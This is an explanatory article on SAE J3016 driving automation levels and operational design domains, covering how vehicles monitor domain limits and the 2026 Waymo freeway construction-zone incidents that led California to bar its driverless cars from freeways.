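# Driving automation levels and the certification of self-driving cars outside their mapped domains

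## What do the driving levels and the operational design domain mean?

Driving automation is the use of hardware and software to do part or all of the work of driving for sustained stretches of a trip. It ranges from cruise controls that keep their distance from the car ahead to taxis that carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Engineers, regulators and journalists sort these systems into six driving automation levels, from 0 to 5. Most of the systems work only under conditions that their makers declare in advance, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Those conditions make up the system's operational design domain (the domain, for short). The level is defined more narrowly than a grade of driving skill, though people often treat it as one, and the domain covers much of what they want to know about a system.

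The scale comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard usually called J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, first issued J3016 in 2014. It took most of the scheme from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added a sixth level at the top for full automation. SAE International and the International Organization for Standardization jointly revised the standard in April 2021. According to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), the main changes were a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support. The 2021 version remains current until its successor appears. Work on the successor began in August 2023, according to the project page for *Taxonomy and definitions for terms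 related to driving automation systems* from DIN, the German standards body.

### The driving task and the fallback

Everything in J3016 rests on a definition of driving. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle in traffic, and SAE International lists six parts of it:

- steering
- accelerating and braking
- monitoring the surroundings, which means detecting and classifying objects and events and preparing a response
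- carrying out that response
- planning manoeuvres
- making the car conspicuous, with lights, horn and signals

The driving task does not include choosing the destination, the route or the time of departure, so a passenger who types an address into a screen is not driving in this sense.

A system counts as driving automation only if it does some of the driving on a sustained basis, from one event on the road to the next. Automatic emergency braking does not qualify because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged. Conventional cruise control does not qualify either, because it holds a set speed regardless of what the car in front is doing. A car with only these two features is still at Level 0.

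An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that together perform the whole dynamic driving task while engaged. The term covers only Levels 3, 4 and 5. At Levels 1 and 2, a system does part of the task and a person does the rest.

Eventually an ADS will be unable to continue driving, for example because a radar fails or because its domain is limited to motorways and the motorway ends. The response is called the fallback. A person can perform it by taking over the driving, or by parking the car if it is no longer fit to drive. An ADS performs it by bringing the car to a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Ideally, the car moves to the hard shoulder, turns on its hazard lights and calls for help. Stopping in its lane is worse, but can also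 satisfy the definition.

Driving and fallback are distinct functions, and a system can have the first without the second. It may handle a traffic jam well but have no reliable way to get off the road when a sensor fails. Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether the system can perform the fallback without a human.

### Levels 0 to 5

Two questions do most of the sorting: who watches the road, and who is the fallback?

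| Level | Name in J3016 | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system, one part each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
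| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

From Level 0 to Level 2, the answer to both questions is the driver. Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the car ahead, is a Level 1 feature. When it runs together with a feature that keeps the car centred in its lane, the car is operating at Level 2. A Level 2 system detects some things for itself, but it cannot recognise or respond to every event, so the driver has to supervise it the whole time. This is true even of newer Level 2 systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) points out that users may struggle to tell these hands-off systems apart from Level 3.

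At Level 3 the system watches the road. The person in the driver's seat can stop supervising but must resume driving when the system issues a takeover request (called a "request to intervene" in J3016). SAE International compares this to hearing a fire alarm, which people can respond to without having monitored it. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. The person must also respond to an obvious mechanical failure, even without a request. For example, they should notice and take over if a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, but they aren't expected to do so if the glass falls out of a side mirror.

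A Level 4 system provides its own fallback. Someone using a Level 4 motorway feature may be asleep when the motorway ends. The system may well sound an alert first, because the person will need to drive the rest of the way home, but it must be able to bring the car to a minimal risk condition even if they don't wake up.

A feature that can perform the fallback most but not all of the time is still Level 3, not Level 4. Some Level 3 features, for example, can pull over on their own where there is a clear shoulder but need a person where there is none. J3016 does not allow fractional levels such as 3.5.

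*Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, Tellis's summary of a joint project by six carmakers, compares one traffic-jam feature at Levels 2, 3 and 4. The car is on a straight road when debris falls from a truck, and debris in the road is outside the feature's domain. At Level 2 the system need not detect the debris, because the driver is watching and has to deal with it. At Level 3 the system must detect that it is nearing the limit of its domain, early enough for a driver who was not watching to take over. At Level 4 it must also find a safe place to stop and drive the car there, and it should keep control if handing over would be dangerous. According to Tellis, sensing at Level 3 has to be as good as at Levels 4 and 5 in every respect except finding that safe place.

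### The operational design domain

SAE International defines the domain as the operating conditions under which a system or feature is "specifically designed to function". The usual ones are:

- geographic area
- type of road
- speed
- density of traffic
- weather
- time of day and lighting
- the presence or absence of things such as lane markings, barriers and roadworks

One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is a truck that carries parts along a prescribed route from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only during the day.

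Together, these conditions make up a feature's single domain, and the feature works as designed only when all of them are met. Operators of driverless cars often work in a mapped domain, meaning one whose area includes only roads they have surveyed in detail. The mapped area is only one of the domain's conditions, though it is easily mistaken for the whole domain. A vehicle can therefore leave its domain without moving, as the military-base vehicle does every evening. Similarly, if a driverless taxi's domain is a surveyed city centre in weather without snow, the taxi is outside its domain when snow starts to fall, even though it is on the same street and has the same detailed map.

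A domain can also be defined without a boundary on a map. Another of the standard's examples is a feature for any well-maintained, access-controlled motorway in slow traffic and fair weather.

SAE International does not count every passing change in conditions as an exit from the operational design domain, and leaves it to the automated driving system to determine when a change is serious enough for the fallback. For example, a Level 3 motorway feature that needs visible lane lines may get through a short stretch of worn lines by following the car ahead or a digital map, and issue a takeover request only when the lines stay hidden for longer. Level 3 and Level 4 features must monitor and enforce their own limits, and must not engage outside them. The definitions of Levels 1 and 2 contain no such requirement, so the driver has to judge whether a driver-assistance feature suits the road.

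A system can also meet conditions inside its domain that it cannot handle alone. In one of the standard's examples, a Level 4 car meets unannounced roadworks and cannot find a way around them. A remote employee sends it a new path, which the car then drives by itself. This is remote assistance, in which the person helping does not steer.

The manufacturer sets both the level and the domain. The domain's limits generally reflect what the technology can do, but SAE International notes that they may also reflect the vehicle's design or business concerns such as expected revenue and risk management. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the declared domain alone whether the system could drive acceptably beyond it.

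### A level belongs to a feature

A feature is one function of a driving automation system, at one level and in one domain, and a car can have several. For example, a car might have a Level 2 feature for city streets, a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams in dry weather, and a Level 4 feature that parks the car in certain car parks.

A driver pulls out of her street with no automation engaged, so the car is at Level 0. On the main road she switches on a city feature that steers and controls the speed. The car is now at Level 2, and she is still the driver. If a cyclist swerves and the feature does not react, she has to brake. She would still be the driver if she were reading her phone, because a person's role under J3016 is the one the system's design assigns them, whether or not they perform it.

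On the motorway, the driver joins a queue and engages the traffic-jam feature. Because the feature is Level 3, she need not watch the road while it is driving. Ten minutes later the queue clears, so the feature reaches the limit of its operational design domain and issues a takeover request. She takes over. If she had ignored the request, the car might have braked to a halt in its lane as a last resort, but SAE International treats that as a separate function of the vehicle, so it would not have made the feature Level 4.

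At the car park, the driver gets out and sends the car to find a space. It is now driving at Level 4 with nobody inside, and if a sensor fails, the system has to bring the car to a safe stop without her.

The car has no single level. Within one commute it operated at Levels 0, 2, 3 and 4, perhaps with the same cameras and computer throughout. A car advertised as "Level 4" might operate at that level only when parking. The exception is a vehicle built to run without a driver on every trip, such as a driverless taxi or a campus shuttle, where the level of the driving feature also describes the whole vehicle.

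### Two axes on one scale

The tasks a system performs and the conditions under which it performs them can vary independently. SAE International calls them "orthogonal" and states that J3016 combines them into a single set of levels for simplicity. As the table above shows, each step up to Level 4 transfers another part of the work from the person to the system, while the step from Level 4 to Level 5 changes only the domain.

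A level number alone does not fully describe a feature from Level 1 to Level 4. SAE International requires the level and the domain together and calls the pair a usage specification, such as "Level 4, at low speeds, in designated urban centres". *Driving Automation Definitions*, a short lay guide to J3016, treats the pair as the developer's promise to the public about what the feature can do.

A level number can mislead badly when it is given without the operational design domain. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, behind barriers that keep out traffic, pedestrians and most unexpected events. A Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. The standard therefore describes the levels as names, not ranks, although Kim and colleagues observe that people still use them as a ranking.

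A Level 4 designation means that the system will not engage outside its operational design domain. If the system is about to leave the domain while driving, it will bring the car to a minimal risk condition unless a person takes over, and it may travel briefly beyond the limit to do so. The designation does not indicate how well the system would drive if it continued outside the domain.

Level 5 removes the domain limit, with some qualifications. SAE International defines it as the ability to drive anywhere in the system's region of the world, in all road conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage. The maker may not exclude night, rain or particular districts. A Level 5 system may still pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm or at a flooded road, as a person would have to. It may also stop at a national border for legal or commercial reasons, but not because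 the technology falls short.

The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026, updated in July) lists Level 5 as still in development, with no deployments and no vehicles on sale. Level 3 features have been available in a few private cars since 2021. The driverless taxis in Atlanta, Austin, Las Vegas, Los Angeles and Phoenix are Level 4. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, says Level 4 systems can drive only "in limited service areas, not universally".

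## Does a level measure how well a system drives?

A driving automation level records how the manufacturer has divided the work of driving between the system and a person, not how well the system does its share. SAE International writes in J3016 that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", based on what the manufacturer designed the feature to do.

### How a feature gets its level

The manufacturer first decides what role the person will play, and that role determines the level. SAE International publishes a flowchart for working out the level, but warns that the flowchart's questions cannot be answered by observation.

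According to SAE International, no complete set of tests could conclusively establish the level of an automated driving system. If an inspector rides in a car for a month and the car never needs help, the feature could be Level 4, a Level 3 feature that has not yet needed to request a takeover, or a Level 2 feature whose driver was supposed to be watching throughout.

The level follows from the design, so bad driving does not automatically lower it. A feature designed for Level 5 remains Level 5 on a road it cannot drive. A Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 when a test driver intervenes, and the standard sets no limit on how often the driver may do so. A prototype that needs intervention at every second junction can therefore have the same level as a taxi that carries passengers with no one in the driver's seat.

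SAE International also states that J3016 imposes no requirements and implies no judgement of a system's performance. For example, a feature that occasionally relies on a remote person for the fallback does not meet the definition of Level 4, but SAE International says it would be wrong to call it "unsafe" for that reason. By the same logic, meeting the definition does not show that a feature is safe.

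A level still gives some information about ability. SAE International expects manufacturers to assign the level based on what they know from design, development and testing, so an honest Level 4 label means the maker believes the system can manage its own fallback, though outsiders seldom see the maker's evidence. Within one domain, a higher level also requires more of the system, as in Tellis's example of debris falling from a truck, but real systems seldom share a domain.

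Airport shuttles on closed tracks operate at Level 4, while MB.Drive Assist Pro, which Mercedes-Benz showed journalists in November 2026, attempts something much harder at Level 2. Bierenkoven reports in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* that the driver enters an address and the car heads there through the streets of San Francisco while the driver keeps watch.

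| System | Level | Domain | Evidence of how well it drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport shuttles | 4 | A fixed, enclosed course without other traffic | Decades of service |
| Driverless taxis in US cities | 4 | Limited service areas on public streets | Crash records over miles with no human driver |
| First Level 3 feature approved in Germany | 3 | Slow motorway traffic | Type approval (an authority's permission before sale) |
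| Mercedes-Benz MB.Drive Assist Pro | 2 | City streets, from address to address | Journalists' test drives |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 2 | City streets and motorways | Crash reports, with no public mileage to match them as of 2022 |

Shi, a researcher at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt), dates the German approval to December 2021. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who writes about automated vehicle safety, noted that US carmakers must report some Level 2 crashes but that nobody outside the companies knows how many miles the systems drove, so nobody can calculate a reliable crash rate (*What Happens After The Industry's JohnnyCab Adventure?*, 2022).

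A car can gain a level when its domain shrinks. Tesla aims to let customers' cars drive without supervision inside its Robotaxi zones from the second quarter of 2027, according to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026). If Tesla designs that feature to perform its own fallback, a car could operate at Level 4 inside a zone and at Level 2 just outside it, with the same cameras and driving ability.

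### Names or ranks?

SAE International calls its levels "nominal, rather than ordinal". The numbers on a nominal scale are only names, like those of bus routes, while the order of an ordinal scale, such as exam grades, has meaning. SAE International says the levels do not rank features by merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment. Audi's history is consistent with the last point, since Carscoops' *Audi Gives Its Biggest SUV Level 2 Hands-Free Driving* (2026) reports that the company has launched hands-free Level 2 driving in its biggest SUV years after giving up on Level 3.

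The denial goes further than the definitions support, though. With each step up to Level 4, the system takes on more of the work, and the names "partial", "conditional", "high" and "full" are words of degree. SAE International itself describes a "step-wise progression through the levels", and in its example of the Level 5 feature on an impossible road, it says that the feature would not be "demoted" to Level 4. So the levels are ordered by how much of the driving the system takes on. This is separate from how well the system drives, and readers easily confuse the two.

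Researchers also treat the levels as a measure of capability. *Cybersecurity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presents them as a standard way to describe what vehicles can do and to track the technology's progress. Jalopnik's *Lots Of People Seem To Completely Misunderstand The Autonomy Levels* collected comments from people who expected Tesla's Level 2 system to grow into Level 5. One argued that Level 2 driving supplies the data needed for Level 5. That may prove true of some company's engineering, but the definitions don't imply it.

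Stayton and Stilgoe (Technology and Society, 2020) partly blame the scheme itself, which they think implies that progress means more autonomy. They also note that early versions of J3016 used the heading "system capability" for what later became the operational design domain. An interviewer for SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), traced much of the public controversy to the levels' summary chart, which SAE had by then modified two or three times.

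Kim and colleagues studied how people use the levels in practice. Their main evidence is a three-hour workshop at a 2023 conference with seven experts from universities, research institutes, a vehicle authority, carmakers and suppliers. The experts split into groups representing drivers, manufacturers and policymakers, and discussed how each would use a classification. The researchers also reviewed existing classifications, media coverage and the owner's manuals of Level 2 systems such as Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise.

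Kim and colleagues found that manufacturers use the levels in press releases and on websites but use product names instead in manuals. They also found that policymakers use the levels to explain the technology to the public but refer to specific features and requirements when drafting rules. They conclude that many people treat a higher level as more advanced or more desirable.

Seven volunteers can show that this reading exists, but not how common it is. No group of ordinary drivers gave its own views. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and European and that the desk research was illustrative. One of the five researchers works at BASt, which devised both the forerunner of the SAE levels and one of the alternatives the article discusses.

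Kim and colleagues, who include Harms, cite a 2021 survey by Harms and others in four European countries. It found that 92% of consumers thought many brands already sold self-driving cars, when no car with a Level 3 system was yet on sale in Europe. Kim and colleagues do not give the sample size. Other polls found lower figures. What Car?'s *More than half of drivers think they can buy a self-driving car* reports 52% of 2,000 drivers in the UK and 72% of 2,000 in the US, and Thatcham Research's *Automated Driving hype is dangerously confusing drivers, study reveals* puts the worldwide figure at 71%.

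The spread may be partly due to the wording. In Streetsblog USA's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021), Koopman criticised another survey for asking about "self-driving" cars, a term that people apply to anything from Level 1 to Level 5 and that J3016 advises against. A respondent who calls a lane-centring car "self-driving" may still understand what it does. These percentages also do not show that the SAE levels caused the belief, since many respondents may never have heard of the levels.

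### What a maker gains by declaring Level 2

The manufacturer chooses the level and has reasons to choose a low one. At Level 2, the person in the driver's seat is the driver, even if they do little of the driving. J3016 assigns that role in a technical sense and leaves liability to the law, but a manufacturer that has told its customers to supervise the system can blame them after a crash. According to Koopman, US federal and state rules and proposals as of 2022 dealt with Levels 3 to 5 and mostly did not cover Level 2. A company can therefore declare its system Level 2 to regulators while advertising it in terms that suggest a higher level.

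Tesla sells its Level 2 system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the United States and as Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. It changed the European name after Germany called the old one misleading, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026).

Names and sales talk can change what drivers expect. *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* reports an experiment in which 90 drivers trained on the same real system and then drove a car equipped with it. The researchers told some drivers that the system was called AutonoDrive and stressed its capabilities, and told the rest that it was called DriveAssist and stressed its limitations. Neither group received deliberately misleading information.

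AutoInc.'s *AAA Cautions Consumers* reports that the AutonoDrive group was more likely to think the system could do things it could not. Of that group, 42% said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the other group. The groups received different training as well as different names, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the name. Advertising usually combines the two as well.

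Outsiders have little to check such impressions against. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in which a Tesla crossed a median and killed a man. Tesla's data show that the car's driver assistance was engaged, but redactions hide the details.

Companies also use "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" to market systems that do more than keep to a lane. These labels have no official definition, and J3016 rules out qualified levels. The Mercedes system in San Francisco is labelled "Level 2++", as are the prototypes in Carscoops' *Fiat And Maserati Introduce Level 2++ Hands-Free Driving Prototypes* (2026). *Why L2++ might be the bridge between hype and reality* (Partridge, 2026) treats the category as a possible step towards autonomy. The driver must still watch the road the whole time, although the plus signs suggest that a system is close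 to Level 3.

Koopman would rather define "Level 2+" than ban the term. *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024) proposes that it should mean a Level 2 feature that can also change roads at a junction or interchange. Regulators would then treat such a feature like Level 3. A feature that only keeps its lane or changes lanes on the same road would remain Level 2.

Koopman's reason is that supervising a turn differs from supervising cruise control. A driver waits for a gap in the traffic before accelerating, but a supervisor may not learn that the system has misjudged the gap until the car is moving into it. If the system has made the same turn correctly a hundred times, the supervisor will be less ready to brake on the next one.

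Koopman also accuses companies, Tesla above all, of releasing prototypes of Level 3 and 4 systems to customers as Level 2. The flowchart is little help here, because a Level 4 prototype with a trained test driver and a Level 2 product with its owner at the wheel can behave identically. Their levels differ because of what the maker intends. Koopman suggests looking at the system's faults instead. An owner who knows that a system overlooks some objects can perhaps watch for them, but nobody should expect an ordinary driver to correct a sudden swerve into oncoming traffic.

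These blog posts argue from known crashes and the limits of human attention, not from new studies. The junction rule would be easy to write into law, but it concerns what a feature attempts, so a feature that turns corners very well and one that turns them badly would both be Level 2+.

### The case for the levels

Much of this criticism faults J3016 for not doing something its drafters said it was not meant to do. In the 2021 interview in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, a representative of the SAE effort called the standard "a convention" that could have been different but is at least comprehensive and coherent. The representative added that people could not have these arguments without the language J3016 supplies. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), an SAE report for the standard's tenth anniversary, credits it with giving engineers common terms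 from which to learn.

Kim and colleagues also accept that the levels make communication easier. An engineer can let a colleague know who watches the road and who takes over just by saying "Level 3", whether the system drives well or poorly.

SAE International never offered a safety rating, but it did want the public, not just experts, to use the levels. Kim and colleagues describe J3016 as written for specialists, which is true of its prose. But its guiding principles include being useful to "media, and public discourse", and slides that SAE International presented in 2017 gave customer education and regulation among the reasons for having levels.

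### Would another scheme measure competence?

Most of the proposed alternatives replace the numbers with words. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, distinguishes assisted, automated and autonomous driving, and BASt adopted the same three modes in 2021 to explain the technology to users. In assisted driving, the person remains fully responsible. In automated driving, the vehicle is responsible until it prompts the person to take over, and in autonomous driving, nobody has to intervene.

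Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, sorts systems by whether they require the driver's eyes on the road, the driver's hands on the wheel, or a driver at all. This separates hands-on from hands-off systems, which J3016 groups together at Level 2. Mobileye has also promoted its technology as "L2+", as Kim and colleagues show. Koopman's 2021 list has assistive, supervised, automated and autonomous modes, plus one for road testing, so a prototype with a test driver no longer shares a category with a finished product.

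These schemes make it clearer what the person in the driver's seat should do. None measures how well a system drives, because they sort systems mainly by the person's role, as J3016 does. Kim and colleagues come closer by proposing to describe a system's capability and domain separately from the human's responsibilities. But they do not say how to measure capability, and they warn that a clearly better classification is hard to design.

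Measuring competence requires tests with stated criteria. Engineers use the term "behavioural competency", which *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) adopts from an industry guideline, for a capability that an automated driving system has demonstrated under particular domain conditions, with observable and measurable outcomes. An example could be giving way to a pedestrian at an unlit crossing in the rain.

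Another SAE document, J3237, supplies metrics and groups them by the data they require. An outside observer can compute the "black box" metrics without any data from the system. "Grey box" metrics need data on the system's status, and "white box" metrics need full access to its internal data. This work uses terms from J3016, such as "operational design domain", but J3016 sets no passing score. Results apply to the conditions of the test, so a system that yields reliably on dry city streets may still do badly in snow.

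## How does a car know that it is leaving its domain?

An automated driving system has to enforce the limits of its operational design domain, so it must check throughout a trip that every condition of the domain still holds. Some checks are easy, such as comparing the car's position with a map, which the car can do many times a second with few errors. Others require the car to interpret what is in front of it, and these failed repeatedly on American roads in 2026, most visibly when driverless taxis drove into closed freeway lanes in California.

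### Writing the domain down

A computer can only check a domain that someone has written down as a list. The British Standards Institution published a vocabulary for such lists, PAS 1883, in 2020, and the International Organization for Standardization followed with ISO 34503 in 2023. Both standards sort the conditions under three headings:

- scenery, such as the type of road, junctions, tunnels, and temporary structures like roadworks
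- environmental conditions, such as weather, light, smoke or dust, and the car's data connection
- dynamic elements, meaning the other traffic and the car's own speed

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) treats each condition as a yes-or-no test and defines the domain as the set of situations that pass every test.

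Listing a range for each condition separately is often not enough, because conditions interact. A system may cope with 60 miles per hour on a dry road and 30 in heavy rain, but not 60 in heavy rain. A list that allows speeds up to 60 and any amount of rain would permit that dangerous combination. Christensen and colleagues of the German Aerospace Center note that these interactions are the hardest part to specify in advance, especially when they involve the weather.

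Lists of conditions also vary in precision. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines the conditions for a valet-parking system numerically. Rain is light below 0.25 centimetres an hour and heavy at 0.77 or more. Fog has five grades, the worst with visibility under 60 metres.

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, declares much looser limits in California. Its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers freeways, city streets, rural roads and car parks within a mapped area, at all speed limits, at all hours and in all rain and fog. It rules out driverless operation only during "widespread snow or ice accumulation on the roadway", and gives no figure for "widespread". It does not mention roadworks, although PAS 1883 includes them.

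Waymo can also restrict its cars within the declared domain at certain times of day, near certain road features or in certain weather. It calls these limits operating parameters and can change them quickly. Enlarging the mapped area takes longer because the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has to approve the change first (Huneycutt, 2026, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*).

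### Three ways to check a condition

The headings in the standards describe the road and its surroundings, but not how a car would detect that a condition has changed. How reliably it can do this depends heavily on the method it uses.

| How the car finds out | Examples | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| From data it already has | Position, road class, time of day, planned closures | The data are out of date |
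| By measuring | Rain, fog, light, its own speed | The reading is wrong, or the limit is |
| By recognising something in the scene | Cones, floodwater, a police officer directing traffic | The system misses the thing or misreads its meaning |

Conditions known in advance are the safest to rely on because the operator can refuse a route before the car sets off. A planned closure is known in advance only if the road authority publishes it and the operator loads it into the map. Otherwise the car has to detect the closure from the cones when it arrives.

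When the system measures a condition, it can compare the measurement with a limit, although the measurement may be inaccurate. For instance, a camera's estimate of fog may depend on what objects are in the distance.

Scene conditions are much harder to check, because the car has to identify an object and work out what it means. A line of cones across a lane closes the lane, but a stack of cones on a lorry does not. An officer's raised hand overrides a green light if the officer is directing traffic, but not if they are waving to a colleague. The neural networks that recognise objects also tend to get worse in the dark and in bad weather, so measured conditions like these can make the check on scene conditions less reliable.

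### Monitoring during a trip

Run-time monitoring is the continuous comparison of current conditions with the domain. In outline, it works like this:

1. Before the trip, the operator's software checks the route against the map, the hour, the forecast and any restrictions in force that day.
2. On the road, the car keeps estimating the current state of each condition from its map, sensors and object recognition.
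3. It compares each estimate with the limit for that condition.
4. If a condition fails, the system determines whether the failure is likely to last.
5. If the failure will last, the system starts the fallback.

The time available to respond varies greatly between conditions. A forecast of snow gives an operator hours. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 29 metres a second. If its cameras first detect a row of cones at 150 metres, it has roughly five seconds to recognise the closure and respond.

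The monitor can be right or wrong in two ways, which gives four cases:

| | The monitor reports "inside" | The monitor reports "outside" |
|---|---|---|
| **The car is inside its domain** | The car drives on as designed | False alarm: the car stops or hands over for no reason |
| **The car is outside its domain** | Unrecognised exit: the car drives on in conditions its makers did not design for | Recognised exit: the fallback begins |

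False alarms are a nuisance and sometimes a hazard, because a car that stops needlessly can block traffic. Failing to recognise an exit from the domain is more dangerous, because nothing then triggers the fallback that defines Level 4. The car may never pull over, even if it has an excellent routine for doing so.

Reducing false alarms tends to increase missed exits, and vice versa. Suppose a domain has ten conditions, and the check on each one raises a false alarm 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one check will raise a false alarm about 10% of the time. No taxi service could run like that, so engineers have a strong reason to loosen the limits, but then more real exits go undetected.

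### Drawing the boundary from data

Christensen and colleagues propose drawing the domain's boundary from recorded data instead of asking experts to write it. Each recorded situation in the domain becomes a point, with one coordinate for each parameter, such as speed or visibility. The method centers a bell-shaped curve on each point. A new situation scores 1 if it matches a recorded one exactly, 0.61 if it is one curve width away, and 0.14 if two widths away.

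Scores from several recorded situations combine by the formula 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)…, where a and b are the separate scores. A situation one width away from each of two recorded situations has separate scores of 0.61, so its combined score is 1 − 0.39 × 0.39, or about 0.85. If the combined score reaches a set threshold, the situation counts as inside the domain.

It would be simpler to stretch a boundary tightly around all the recorded points, but this can enclose conditions that do not belong in the domain. If the records contain only fast driving in dry weather and slow driving in heavy rain, the boundary would also enclose medium speeds in medium rain, which nobody has tried. The bell curves exclude those conditions unless there are recorded points nearby.

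Engineers first choose an error rate, which Christensen and colleagues call the false-exclusion budget. The engineers then hold back some of the in-domain records and use them to set the threshold so that the monitor wrongly rejects no more than the chosen share of such situations. With a budget of 1%, about one in-domain situation in a hundred would cause a false alarm, provided that future trips resemble the records.

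The false-exclusion budget does not limit missed exits. The method does guarantee that every recorded situation known to be outside the domain stays outside, because it narrows the nearby curves until they exclude it. An unrecorded exit will also score low if it lies far from the data. But the method can only use the parameters it has, so if those are speed, light, rain and visibility, it cannot distinguish a closed freeway lane on a clear night from an open one. Christensen and colleagues tested their method on artificial data and an aviation problem, where conditions such as altitude are easier to express as numbers than an officer's gesture.

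For their valet-parking system, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance start with the hazard of hitting a pedestrian, trace the events that could lead to it, and list the conditions that make each event more likely, such as low sun or a wet surface. A Bayesian network, a model of linked probabilities, then combines the current conditions with what is known about the object detector's training data and testing. It estimates how likely the detector is to work correctly at that moment and how uncertain that estimate is.

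A confidence estimate lets a driving system respond gradually, for example by slowing down as confidence drops. Simulations can also help refine the domain's limits, but one example shows the risk of leaving that to an algorithm. Under one set of light and visibility conditions, the learned rules put the car outside its domain at 50 kilometres an hour but back inside it at 60 if the rain is not too heavy, a result an engineer would want explained before trusting either limit.

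Christensen and colleagues left neural networks out of their monitor because, they argue, a learned monitor would need its own training, safety assurance and even operational design domain. That is sensible for a monitor that checks altitude and speed. But a monitor that has to recognise traffic cones needs the same kind of learned system as the one that drives the car.

### The California freeway restriction

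Waymo tested its cars on California freeways for years before it began offering public rides on them in November 2025. By November 2026, it had twice stopped freeway service because its cars kept entering construction zones.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form in which Waymo had to describe the defect itself, the first incidents were six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026. The cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. The road works were planned, so the cars' maps could in principle have included the closures. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes.

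On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. Because Waymo owns all its cars, this kind of recall means filing a report with NHTSA and updating the software, without anyone taking a car to a garage. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and allowed more remote assistance for cars that entered one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

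The fix was not enough. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The next day, highway patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, using their patrol cars to hold back the vehicles behind them and clear the road ahead. A Waymo car tried to overtake them and drove briefly onto the shoulder. Video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

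On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers Waymo's driverless permits for both commercial service and testing. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman said the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones with workers present. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that Groveman also cited the incidents of 18 May.

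The DMV will lift the restriction once Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, which includes proving that the cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV has given no date.

Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and Potter quotes the company as calling them "largely isolated incidents". Eleven incidents in about six weeks could be a small or a large share of the closures that Waymo's cars met. The low overall rate of injury crashes that Waymo reports does not show which, since a car can drive through a work zone without hitting anyone.

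The company also paused freeway rides outside California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas that had freeway rides: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car.

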